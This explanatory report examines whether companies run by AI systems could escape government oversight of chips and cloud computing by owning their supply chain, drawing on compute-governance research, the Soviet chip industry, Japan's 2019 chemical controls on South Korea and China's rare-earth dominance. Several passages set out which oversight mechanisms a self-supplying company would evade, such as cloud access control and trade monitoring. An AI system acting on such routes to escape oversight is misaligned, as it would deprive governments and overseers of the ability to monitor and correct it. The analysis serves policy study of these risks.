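# Whether AI-run companies could escape oversight of chips and cloud computing by owning their supply chain

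## AI-run companies and the supply chain for computing

Large AI models run on thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres, and only a few companies can supply the necessary equipment and services. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all AI processors, and three American companies rent out most of the world's cloud computing. By regulating a handful of suppliers, governments can learn who is obtaining computing power and stop some buyers from getting it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which require a licence to send goods, software or technology to certain countries or users.

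*Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models. A *chokepoint* is a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can monitor supply, set conditions on it or stop it. *Supplier leverage* is the power a government exercises over a company through the company's suppliers.

A government can use suppliers to control a company only while the company has to buy from them. If the company makes an input itself, which economists call vertical integration, the government has no seller of that input to instruct. Firms often integrate for ordinary reasons such as cost and reliability. Companies run largely by AI systems might go further and invest their profits in chip factories and power plants until no supplier could constrain them. How realistic this is depends on how hard the supply chain is to copy, which many states and firms have tried to do, and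 on what a government can still do to a company that has succeeded.

### A scale of company autonomy

An autonomous AI enterprise is a company in which AI systems make most operating and investment decisions, with little or no human approval. Real firms will rarely fall clearly inside or outside that definition, so it works better as one end of a scale. *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) describes four stages. In the first, people make every decision with little or no use of AI; most companies were at this stage when the paper was written. In the second, AI supports decisions that people still make. The paper's example is the airline Ryanair, whose software adjusts ticket prices while managers decide where to fly and how to respond to a price war. In the third, AI systems lead daily operations, while people set objectives and step in selectively. In the fourth, which the paper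 calls an autonomous business model, AI systems sense changes, make decisions and adapt across the whole business, and people keep only high-level strategy and governance.

Even that fourth stage falls short of the case at issue. Bohnsack and de Wet compare it to a self-driving car in which a human still sets the destination. A company that built its own supply chain on the initiative of its AI systems would need those systems to choose the destination as well: to decide on entering chipmaking, commit the capital and hold to the plan for years. The scale therefore needs one more step, at which AI systems set strategy and spend capital without human approval. (A human owner could order the same programme at any earlier stage. The AI would then matter as cheap labour, and the decision to escape oversight would be a person's.)

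A firm's place on the scale depends on permission as much as on ability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework that a large enterprise developed for its own reviews, rates what an AI agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do. The top capability level covers agents that can run entire operations, such as unmanned manufacturing and self-running supply chains. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) also treats autonomy as a design decision, so it need not rise with capability. A company could own a system able to run a chip factory and still require a human to sign every purchase order.

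According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (September 2026), fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation. The businesses closest to being fully AI-run are small and digital, such as the three that the startup Skyfall AI bought and that its AI system, Steve-001, now runs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). Skyfall AI says a human owner still sets the direction. Nobody has identified a fully AI-run company, so nobody knows of one that owns chip production. The closest example in chip production is Terafab, a chip factory project, but people run the company behind it.

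No AI system has legal personhood, and identifiable humans are ultimately responsible for what a company does, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). American company law may leave a gap, though. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), drawing on work by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, describes how a person could form a limited liability company, sign an operating agreement that lets software govern it, and then withdraw. The company would still exist legally but have no human member. An ordinary corporation is less suitable, because shareholders keep control of it even if they abolish the board. According to the same paper, a company whose owners nobody can trace is a harder problem, since an order or a fine needs someone to receive it.

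### From silicon to rented computing

The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* is the broadest recent survey of the supply chain, with market shares mostly from 2024 and 2025. Newer figures exist for the stages that change fastest. For foundries, the companies whose factories (*fabs*) make chips that others designed, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) report figures from the research firm TrendForce. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) covers memory. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for cloud rental. A dash in the table marks a stage without a dependable public figure.

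| Stage | Leading suppliers | Latest share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan) | — | |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Arm (UK) | Together over 60% of design software and 70% of licensed circuit blocks | OECD |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Nvidia over 80% of graphics processors for AI, 2025 | OECD |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole maker of EUV lithography machines | OECD |
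| Fabs | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Focus Taiwan; Evertiq |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); Intel, Amkor (US); JCET (China) | — | |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Dell, Supermicro (US) | — | |
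| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | — | |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (US) | 26%, 19% and 16%, third quarter of 2026 | Haranas |

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The chip factory, or fab, also needs photoresist, a coating that reacts to light, and many gases and other chemicals. Japanese firms are strong in both wafers and photoresist. A fab can't run without photoresist, though the machines further along the chain tend to get more attention.

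Engineers have to design a chip before a fab can make it. They lay out and test the circuits in specialised software, and they license ready-made blocks for common functions. Each foundry releases a development kit, and the software firms build their tools around it so that designs will suit that foundry's process. A company that opened its own fab would have to produce its own kit and get the software to work with it. The design itself takes thousands of engineers years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nvidia's rivals are also at a disadvantage because most AI developers write for CUDA, the software environment Nvidia built around its chips.

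Lithography prints the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and the newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres, which draws much finer features. Only ASML has brought EUV machines to market. Nikon and Canon of Japan sell the older kind, and China is trying to build its own. ASML has more control over the chain than any other company, but it has been unable or unwilling to make everything it uses. It bought the firm that supplied its light sources and took a 24.9% stake in the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts, yet it still manages what the OECD describes as a vast and complex network of suppliers.

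Fabs differ by *process node*, a generation of chipmaking technology with a nominal size such as 7 nanometres, where smaller is newer. TSMC's share of all foundry revenue understates its dominance in AI chips. In 2024 the company's leadership said that 99% of AI accelerators were made with its technology. SMIC, China's largest foundry, raised its revenue by 20% in one quarter to more than $3 billion and has nearly caught Samsung in the revenue ranking. But the ranking counts chips of every generation, so it is weak evidence of who could make a competitive AI processor.

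An AI processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside it, without which it runs far below its potential. The ranking of HBM suppliers changes fast. SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% to 50% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates from Korean export statistics that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The suppliers have remained the same three companies in two countries, which matters more to a government that wants to monitor the trade than which company leads.

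*Advanced packaging* joins the processor and its memory closely enough for them to work as one unit. Specialist firms once did most packaging, but for the most advanced chips TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do it in-house. Two chokepoints, chip fabrication and packaging, are therefore merging into one, and a newcomer who wanted to use a packager other than TSMC would be going against the industry trend.

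Server makers then mount the packaged chips on boards with networking, power supplies and cooling. Data centres house the servers and need land, a grid connection and often a lot of water. Energy is the largest part of a data centre's running costs, and in some places energy constraints prevent anyone from building more data centres.

The last stage is cloud rental, in which the owner of a data centre sells time on its machines. Worldwide spending reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55% from a year before, and the three largest sellers took 61% of it. Two AI developers, SpaceX (which had bought the AI company xAI) and Anthropic, were among the ten largest sellers for the first time, with 3% and 2% respectively. Some companies that began as buyers of computing now also sell it, although a company can sell cloud services while renting much of the hardware.

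### Why researchers settled on compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for overseeing AI through this chain, explaining why hardware suits the purpose and what a government might do with it. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The idea was older, since Tim Hwang had drawn attention to hardware in 2018 and American chip controls were already in force.

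Their argument starts from what an AI developer needs: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. They compare these on four properties.

Compute is *detectable* because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts. The paper cites one estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. According to the paper, an owner could still hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and finding a data centre does not reveal what its machines are computing.

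Computing power is *excludable*, meaning that someone can keep others from using it. A chip sits in one place and does one job at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Published data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

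Compute is also *quantifiable* in a way that the talent of a research team is not. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

The fourth property is the *concentrated supply chain*, which, according to the paper, strengthens the other three. The supply chain is also slow to expand. EUV lithography, for example, took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. In the paper's comparison, compute scores "high" on all four properties, and no other input scores "high" on any.

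Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate harmful uses of AI, but they doubt that such rules would suffice for the worst risks without oversight of hardware. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less computing than training it, so copies are hard to find, and thieves can steal even a model that its developer never released. Training uses enough computing power to be noticed. They think overseeing compute during training would improve *visibility* into who is developing what, the *allocation* of computing power towards beneficial projects, and the *enforcement* of rules.

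The case for excludability is weaker here because the power to exclude belongs to whoever possesses the chip. When a developer rents machines from a cloud company, a government can have that company shut the developer out. A developer that owns its machines controls access to them itself, and if it also made them, no seller ever had the chance to refuse the sale. Sastry and colleagues recognize the general danger and list "decoupling" among the limits of their approach, alongside diversion and evasion, but they were chiefly concerned with how controls push people to build around those controls.

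### Four powers, and which of them work today

"Control" of a chokepoint covers four different powers, and a company that integrates does not lose or escape them all at the same time.

The mildest form of oversight is to monitor who obtains chips and cloud computing. Cloud providers already record how many hours of which chips each customer uses, for billing. A regulator can find out who is running large training jobs by combining those records with a *customer identity check*, in which the provider establishes who is really renting. In October 2023 the American government ordered a similar system, under which providers would verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. It revoked the order in January 2025.

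An overseer can also attach conditions to a licence, such as letting a buyer have advanced chips only if they stay in an agreed country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains a fairly simple way to check this. Servers at known places send the chip a coded challenge and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near. The researchers who have studied this most closely think a few dozen servers would be enough, costing under $1 million over several years.

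Governments have used their power to block sales more than any other. Export controls, for example, prevent Chinese foundries from buying ASML's EUV machines at any price.

The last power is to cut off supply after a company has shown that it cannot be trusted. This is simple for rented computing, because the provider can close the account. No similar method exists for chips that the company has bought. Engineers have proposed building chips that would stop working after a set amount of computation unless they received a new licence. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Chips already sold would keep working without a licence.

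Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, complained in an April 2026 paper that policy writers tend to discuss on-chip meters and kill switches without asking whether anyone can build them. The paper sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-step scale from usable now to speculative. A mechanism with several versions can have more than one rating.

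| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; closing cloud accounts; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks across providers; software that locates chips; a chip registry |
| Needs research and development | Meters on the chip; cryptographic proof of what a training run did; off-switches |
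| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

The measures in the usable row are mostly routine administration, less sophisticated than the proposals that attract attention, and some have limits. Power monitoring can find a large cluster but cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published its rate of false alarms. Software that recognises AI training from a machine's activity reached 95% accuracy in tests, but the tests did not include customers who were trying to hide it.

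The ratings in this row do not show which measures depend on how a company obtains its computing power. Billing records and account closures depend on a cloud provider, so a company that computes on its own machines is, as Ansari notes, entirely outside the reach of cloud access control. Export controls and trade data depend on goods changing hands across a border, and a company that also made its machines at home would generate little trade data. Inspection, power monitoring and reporting duties require a state with authority over the site, and they apply whether the site's owner bought its chips or made them.

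Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay concentrated, and that a system of control designed around that concentration is "building on a foundation it cannot control". The passage is about China, but the reasoning also applies to a company, except that a state building its own chip industry, unlike a company, also makes the laws on its own soil. A company could also get around these controls without owning its supply chain. Algorithms improve, so a given ability takes less computing each year, and startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds. A company with modest needs might find it easier to keep its computing small or spread it across many places than to build a chip factory.

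### Two questions

"Could such a company escape oversight?" runs together two questions that call for different evidence.

Owning more of the supply chain often just moves a company's dependence on suppliers back a step. A company that buys servers no longer needs a cloud provider, but it depends on Nvidia or another chip designer. If it designs its own processors, it depends on TSMC, and if it builds a fab, it depends on ASML and on photoresist suppliers. At each step, a government loses one seller it could instruct but may still have another. Whether a company could eventually do without outside suppliers, and how long that would take, depends on the industry.

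The second question is whether the state can still reach the company through *territorial jurisdiction*, its power over the people, land and facilities inside its borders. In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) argues that regulators assume they can identify who is responsible, compel that party to obey, and act within a defined jurisdiction. He expects autonomous organisations to undermine all three assumptions. His main example is an organisation with anonymous owners that trades shares from distant servers, and he may well be right about that kind of business. But a chip factory stands on a known plot, draws power from the local grid and employs people who live nearby. Anonymous ownership would make it harder to find someone to fine, but it would not stop officials from entering the building or disconnecting the power. The more of the supply chain a company owns, the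 more such facilities it needs, so progress on the first question can leave it more exposed to territorial jurisdiction.

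## The Soviet Union's separate chip industry

The longest attempt to build a complete chip industry in isolation began on 8 August 1962, when the Soviet leadership signed a decree founding a centre for microelectronics outside Moscow. Unlike a company, the Soviet state could assign workers and factories by decree and did not need to earn a profit. After more than two decades, Soviet chips were still years behind American ones, and Soviet factories made far fewer chips than American factories did.

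### A town for making everything

American engineers made the first integrated circuits, or chips, in 1958. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet electronics, persuaded Nikita Khrushchev to back a town devoted to them, which was named Zelenograd in 1963. *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, by Malashevich and Malashevich, gives an insider's account, since one of them works for Angstrem, a Zelenograd chip plant. A decree provided for five research institutes and three experimental plants. One institute was to develop production machinery and another special materials, so the plan covered much of the supply chain from the start. By 1966 the materials plant was making 15 kinds of material and the machinery plant 20 kinds of equipment. In 1976 the organisation had 39 enterprises in several cities and almost 80,000 employees.

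The planners could not count on buying these things abroad. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* describes CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, as an informal organisation through which the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions. According to Malashevich and Malashevich, the 17 member countries withheld measuring instruments, materials and precision machines as well as chips, so Soviet industry had to make everything itself. Intelligence services got some Western goods past the restrictions, but only in tiny quantities, and Soviet plants could not copy them exactly because their own materials and equipment were different.

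Soviet leaders caused some of the isolation themselves. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) contrasts them with the governments of Western Europe and Japan, which accepted American dominance in computing and let their industries learn from it. Moscow kept its industry apart and restricted its specialists' travel, which cut them off from the personal contacts through which know-how spreads best. The policy changed in the late 1960s, when a 1967 resolution made imports of foreign computers part of the plan for expanding Soviet production, according to a University of Maryland thesis by Cappiello. From then on, the Soviet Union had its own factories but took many of its designs from abroad.

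### Why copying kept the industry behind

Soviet engineers had begun copying chips much earlier. Around the time Khrushchev gave Zelenograd his support, the engineer Boris Malin came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first chips on sale in the United States. According to a passage from the historian Chris Miller's *Chip War*, reprinted by CPU Shack (2025), Shokin looked at the chip through a microscope and gave his engineers three months to copy it exactly.

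The Soviet Union had sensible reasons to copy. A proven product was unlikely to be badly designed, and Soviet designers had produced some bad designs. Goodman doubts that Soviet factories made more than 1,000 computers in the home-designed Ural-10 family, which appeared at about the same time as IBM's System/360. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970. Copying IBM's design also let the Soviet Union and its allies run software that had cost IBM and its customers billions of dollars.

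Hardware takes much longer to copy than software. According to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a novice could copy a stolen program immediately, but a team of engineers would need one to four years to work out the design of a microprocessor, the chip that does a computer's calculations. They could begin only once they had the original, which its maker had already spent years developing. Then they had to redraw the circuit to suit Soviet production methods. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) estimated that it took at least three years to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production. Meanwhile, the American manufacturer could develop its next chip.

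Studying a finished chip also showed Soviet engineers its circuit, but not how the manufacturer made it with so few rejects. They had to work that out themselves, using machines and chemicals that other Soviet plants were still learning to make. Copying became less useful as chips grew denser. Outside experts at a 1986 conference found that advanced chips had become so hard to take apart and understand that a crash programme of copying had limited value (CIA, *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*, 1987).

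### Lag, output and yield

Comparisons of particular chips give two rather different results. The table's dates for memory chips come from Zelenograd's own history, and its dates for microprocessors come from American intelligence. A 4K chip stores about 4,000 bits.

| American chip | Soviet counterpart | Soviet date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4K memory | Angstrem 4K | 1975 | 1 year | Malashevich and Malashevich |
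| Intel 16K memory | Angstrem 16K | Early 1978 | About 1 year | Malashevich and Malashevich |
| Intel 64K memory | Angstrem 64K | 1979 | None | Malashevich and Malashevich |
| AMD 2901 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 years | CIA, 1985 |
| Motorola 10800 | K1800 | 1982 | 7 years | CIA, 1985 |
| Intel 8086 | K1810 | 1983 | 6 years | CIA, 1985 |

The sources disagree about memory too. CIA analysts put the Soviet Union three to five years behind in 1985, and several years more once they allowed for quality and production capability. They thought the 64K chip had probably reached only sample production by the early 1980s, and in 1987 the CIA reported that Soviet factories were still struggling to improve its low yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Both accounts could be true, since Angstrem's engineers may well have had a working 64K chip in 1979, years before any Soviet factory could make it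 reliably in large numbers.

Malashevich and Malashevich put the Soviet lag in chip development at zero to three years until 1980, but concede that the country was far behind in volume. They explain that the shortage of volume came to damage development because the state put too little money into mass-production factories, so Zelenograd's experimental plants had to fill orders. This left the plants little room to try new materials and processes, and from about 1980 the whole industry fell steadily further behind.

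Western estimates for the later 1980s show a wider gap. The experts at the 1986 conference put Soviet information technology five to ten years or more behind the West and expected a similar gap in 1995. Asia Times (2022) puts the gap at seven to ten years at the end of the decade. The American estimates also have weaknesses, because the analysts worked largely from catalogues, technical journals and a few captured or purchased devices, but they all place the Soviet Union behind.

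Output figures are rougher. According to the CIA's *Progress in the Production of Semiconductors in the USSR and Eastern Europe* (1974), Soviet plants made about 45 million single-piece chips in 1972 and 40 million simpler hybrid circuits, which combine separate components on one base. The CIA had almost no information on yields and suspected that only a fraction of this output was usable. It had heard that a factory had to strip parts from three R-20 computers on the production line to get a fourth one working.

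The comparison is starker for 1983, when companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors. CIA analysts guessed from fragmentary evidence that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. In 1987 the CIA cited an estimate that the same Soviet plants would produce more than ten times as much with American processes and equipment, so a lack of floor space was not what limited production.

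Poor manufacturing also affected chip design. Many Soviet microprocessors were "bit-slice" devices, in which several simple chips share work that a single chip could do. A single chip would have been cheaper and more reliable, but harder to manufacture. Soviet engineers even split up a type of processor that Western and Japanese firms would all have kept on one chip because splitting it was inefficient.

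### Weighing the explanations

Export controls are a better explanation of why the Soviet Union had to make its own machines and materials than of why it made them badly. In the mid-1970s it legally bought a complete factory from Japan, built in Yerevan, to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data on magnetically coated wires. The Japanese handed over the plant in December 1976 with a rated capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than eight million, under 5% of its rated output for that period. CIA analysts attributed the shortfall to the low quality of Soviet metals and found no fault with the Japanese equipment. This was only one factory, and it did not make chips, but it shows that imported machines could fail without good local materials.

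*Selling the Russians the Rope?*, an American study of technology exports, likewise blames the political and economic system for the Soviet Union's poor record of absorbing foreign technology in the fields where it lagged and imported most. Controls still mattered. In 1974 CIA analysts expected that Poland, which had bought a complete chip production line from France, would soon have the most modern chip industry in Eastern Europe.

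Central planning did damage partly by making supplies unreliable. A 1987 CIA comparison found that American managers spent much of their day learning about customers and new techniques, while Soviet managers worried mainly about getting supplies. Deliveries came late and were often of poor quality, so Soviet managers tried to depend as little as possible on other enterprises, in effect integrating vertically. IBM, by contrast, gave up its policy of total vertical control when it built its personal computer and bought many of the parts from outside. The same suppliers then sold to IBM's rivals, and the competition sped up development. A company that makes all its own inputs gives up that benefit, whether people or AI run it.

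But planning alone cannot explain the Soviet lag in chips, because the same planners did much better with other military technologies. In 1985 the Soviet Union was catching up in six of the 20 basic technologies that the Pentagon considered most important militarily, according to CNN Money (1985). The Soviet system seems to have suited chips unusually badly, because designs changed quickly and factories improved by making chips in very large numbers.

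The lack of a consumer market may have greatly held back Soviet chipmaking. In Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*, Miller argues that chipmaking needs enormous scale, which American firms got from civilian customers and the Soviet Union never had. Soviet factories built about 800 computers in 1970, against about 16,000 in the United States, according to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971). Major American chipmakers similarly said that producing at high volume let them quickly see which steps were ruining the most chips. A factory with small orders learns this slowly, so its chips stay expensive and unreliable, which discourages new orders. But the missing market was partly a result of planning, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

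Copying could succeed. Goodman notes that Japanese firms also built computers to IBM's design and were the most successful at it. They had good suppliers and demanding customers, and they competed with IBM for sales. In the Soviet case, copying set a minimum delay. If a copy took at least three years to reach pilot production, copying accounts for perhaps half or more of the four-to-six-year lag that the CIA saw in microprocessors in 1985. Copying does not explain why Soviet plants got so few good chips from so much floor space; the more likely causes are poor materials, weak equipment and low volume.

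Factory records could distinguish between these explanations better than estimates of the overall lag, but American analysts had almost none. If a copied chip made from the same materials had a much higher yield on imported machines than on Soviet ones, that would point to export controls. If chips designed in Zelenograd reached full production no sooner than copies did, the copying policy would matter less than the factories. Yields from Poland's French-built line over several years would help show what a planned economy could do with good equipment.

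### Adequate supply and leading supply

Goodman distinguishes between technology at the frontier and technology that meets its users' needs. Soviet technology remained behind the frontier but often met its users' needs, particularly in weapons. Soviet long-range missiles carried three computers, while the American Minuteman carried one. Individual computers failed during flight tests, but by 1985 the CIA knew of no test failure that it could attribute to the three-computer system. The Soviet military also put new chips into weapons while factories were still making the chips in prototype quantities, which narrowed the gap with the United States in fielded equipment.

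CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority projects that needed only a few, while civilian industry and the allied countries of Eastern Europe had to wait. Even military projects were short of computers fast enough for the heaviest calculations. An American company delivered the first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the analysts did not expect a Soviet one before 1985. They believed that the lack of fast computers had led the Soviet military to delay, scale down or abandon some systems, and that work such as ballistic missile defence was affected most.

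Russia has not caught up since. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *In Russia, the Chips are Down*, about half of the chips made in Russia are defective, and the country imports 70–90% of its chips from China.

The Soviet weapons programme is a poor guide to how self-sufficient in chips an AI company would need to be. A missile designer can make up for unreliable chips by including two spares, but training a leading AI model takes large numbers of fast chips, which the Soviet industry was weakest at producing. A company that reached the Soviet level of self-sufficiency could probably keep its factory controls and older machines running without foreign suppliers, but it would still have to buy its AI processors from someone else.

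## South Korea's chemicals and China's rare earths

Soviet chip plants struggled with poor materials as well as poor machines. South Korea had excellent chip factories, run by Samsung and SK hynix, but they depended on chemicals from Japan. On 1 July 2019 the Japanese government announced stricter export controls on three of these chemicals. In 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and in protective coatings for chipmaking machines. In both cases, owning good factories did not protect the buyer, because the controls applied to materials.

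### What Japan restricted in 2019

Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on photoresist. Hydrogen fluoride etches away material outside the pattern and cleans impurities off the wafer. The third chemical, fluorinated polyimide, is used in smartphone displays, according to Japan Today. A shortage of it would therefore have hurt display makers more than chip fabs.

Japanese exporters could previously get one licence for many shipments. From 4 July they had to apply separately for each contract and give details of the product and its end user, as Makioka and Zhang explain in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024). Japan's trade ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of goods with possible military uses. News reports mostly described the controls as retaliation for a South Korean court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to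 pay compensation for wartime forced labour.

The table shows Japan's share of South Korean imports before and after the controls. The earliest figures for polyimide come from CGTN's *What materials Tokyo put on export restriction list to S. Korea?* (2019), and those for hydrogen fluoride come from Asia Economy's *A Wake-Up Call for Accelerated Localization*. The later figures come from Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*, and those for photoresist also come from SemiMedia (2025).

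| Chemical | Japan's share before | Japan's share afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 93.2% (2018) | 77.4% (2022), 65.4% (2024) | Asia Economy; SemiMedia |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 43.9% (2019, before the controls) | 12.3% (2020), 7.7% (2022) | Asia Economy |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 94% (January–May 2019) | 9.6 percentage points lower in 2022 than in 2019 | CGTN; Asia Economy |

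These shares depend heavily on how narrowly one defines the product. Makioka and Zhang used a broader customs category for polyimide, and in that category Japan supplied only 21% of South Korea's imports in 2018, behind the United States and China.

Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell to 479 tons in July 2019, 83.7% less than in June, according to The Japan Times (2019). Makioka and Zhang estimated that the controls cut the value of these exports by 96.8% in the third quarter, based on a comparison with Japan's sales of similar products and its sales to other countries. Exports were still well below normal in 2021.

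Japan's photoresist exports to South Korea hardly changed, because it had restricted only the type used with EUV lithography, which makes up less than 1% of the customs category by weight. That type costs roughly $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged about $150 a kilogram in 2018. Japan began allowing three-year licences for photoresist again in December 2019, Shilov reported in *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea* (2019). Makioka and Zhang found that the restrictions had no noticeable effect on trade in fluorinated polyimide.

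South Korea's chip and display factories stayed open despite widespread fears of shutdowns, but the controls may have disrupted investment. Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97% in the third quarter of 2019. They suggest that chipmakers put off buying machines because they were unsure they could get the chemicals to run them. That is plausible, but demand for memory chips was also weak at the time.

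### Local production and rerouted supply

The South Korean government put 248.5 billion won, or about $200 million, into research on materials, parts and equipment soon after the controls began, according to Asia Economy's *Dependence on SoBuJang Decreased*. Progress was fastest on hydrogen fluoride. SoulBrain, a chemical company, doubled its planned output of the high-purity liquid form, and SK Materials succeeded in making the gas form, ETNews reported.

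South Korea also bought more hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan. If Korean plants had replaced most of the Japanese supply, total imports should have fallen, but Makioka and Zhang found that they changed little. Total imports are an imperfect measure, though, because the customs category mixes ordinary acid with the very pure kind that fabs need. A Korean plant could import ordinary acid and purify it, which would be real progress in supplying chipmakers but would not reduce total imports. Local production grew, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of Japan's lost share it replaced.

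The most important early substitute for EUV photoresist from Japan came from a partly Japanese company. The value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in the third quarter of 2019, mostly because the price per kilogram rose. Makioka and Zhang connect this to news reports that Samsung had started buying EUV photoresist from a Belgian joint venture between JSR, a Japanese chemical company, and the Belgian research centre IMEC. This let Samsung avoid the Japanese licence, but it still relied partly on a Japanese supplier.

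Samsung and SK hynix had also invested in Inpria, an American maker of EUV photoresist. The Japanese company JSR then bought Inpria, as Jang describes in *Japan Accelerates Semiconductor Process Market Share... Domestic Technology Still 'Scarce'*. The investment gave the Korean chipmakers no lasting independence from Japan, because they did not control who owned Inpria.

Import figures also leave out what foreign companies make inside South Korea. The American company DuPont announced plans for a photoresist plant there, and the Japanese companies Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Sumitomo Chemical already make photoresist in the country, Sumitomo through a subsidiary. When a Japanese company replaces exports with local production, Japan's share of imports falls even though the supplier is the same. Local production does affect government power, because a plant in South Korea is under South Korean jurisdiction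 and its products do not need a Japanese export licence. The parent company may still keep the formula and some of the ingredients in Japan.

Japan announced the end of the controls in March 2023, after 44 months, and South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint at the World Trade Organization, according to *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). South Korea had still not replaced many other Japanese inputs. For example, it bought all its ABF, an insulating film used in the boards that processors sit on, from Japan.

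South Korean chipmakers also shifted some of their dependence to China. A report by the Export-Import Bank of Korea found that reliance on China rose in 2023 for five of six key raw materials for chips (cited in The Korea Times, 2024). For the silicon used in wafers, China's share rose from 68.8% to 75.4% in one year. Industry officials knew the risk, but Chinese materials were cheap.

### Why refining matters more than mining

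Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from each other. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) says the separation can take hundreds of chemical stages. Refiners then turn the separated oxides into very pure metals, and magnet makers combine some of these with iron and boron. The strongest magnets contain the "light" rare earths neodymium and praseodymium. Magnet makers add small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, which are "heavy" rare earths and much scarcer, so that the magnets stay strong at high temperatures.

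China mined about 69% of the world's rare earths in 2025, but it did about 91% of the separation and metal production and made about 94% of the main type of rare earth magnet. It has about 99% of the world's capacity for separating heavy rare earths, according to an estimate by the consultancy CRU that 王 (2026) cites in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*. Over the past decade China's share of mining has fallen while its share of the later stages has risen.

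A country can therefore own a mine and still depend on China. Until 2025 the Mountain Pass mine in California sent ore to China for processing. China in turn depends on foreign mines, particularly in Myanmar, for much of its heavy rare earth supply. In March 2025, after rebels in Myanmar imposed a levy on exports, shipments were 89% lower than a year earlier. Sanderson thinks China's shortage may help explain why it began restricting exports of heavy rare earths a month later.

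Chinese policy also makes it hard for rivals to survive in the later stages. A magnet maker in China gets back the 13% value-added tax on its materials when it exports magnets, but a foreign company that buys the same materials from China does not. The government sets production quotas, which strongly affect world prices. Large quota increases in 2023 and 2024 lowered prices and put financial pressure on projects in other countries. China has restricted exports of its processing technology since at least 2002, so a newcomer may have to develop the methods itself.

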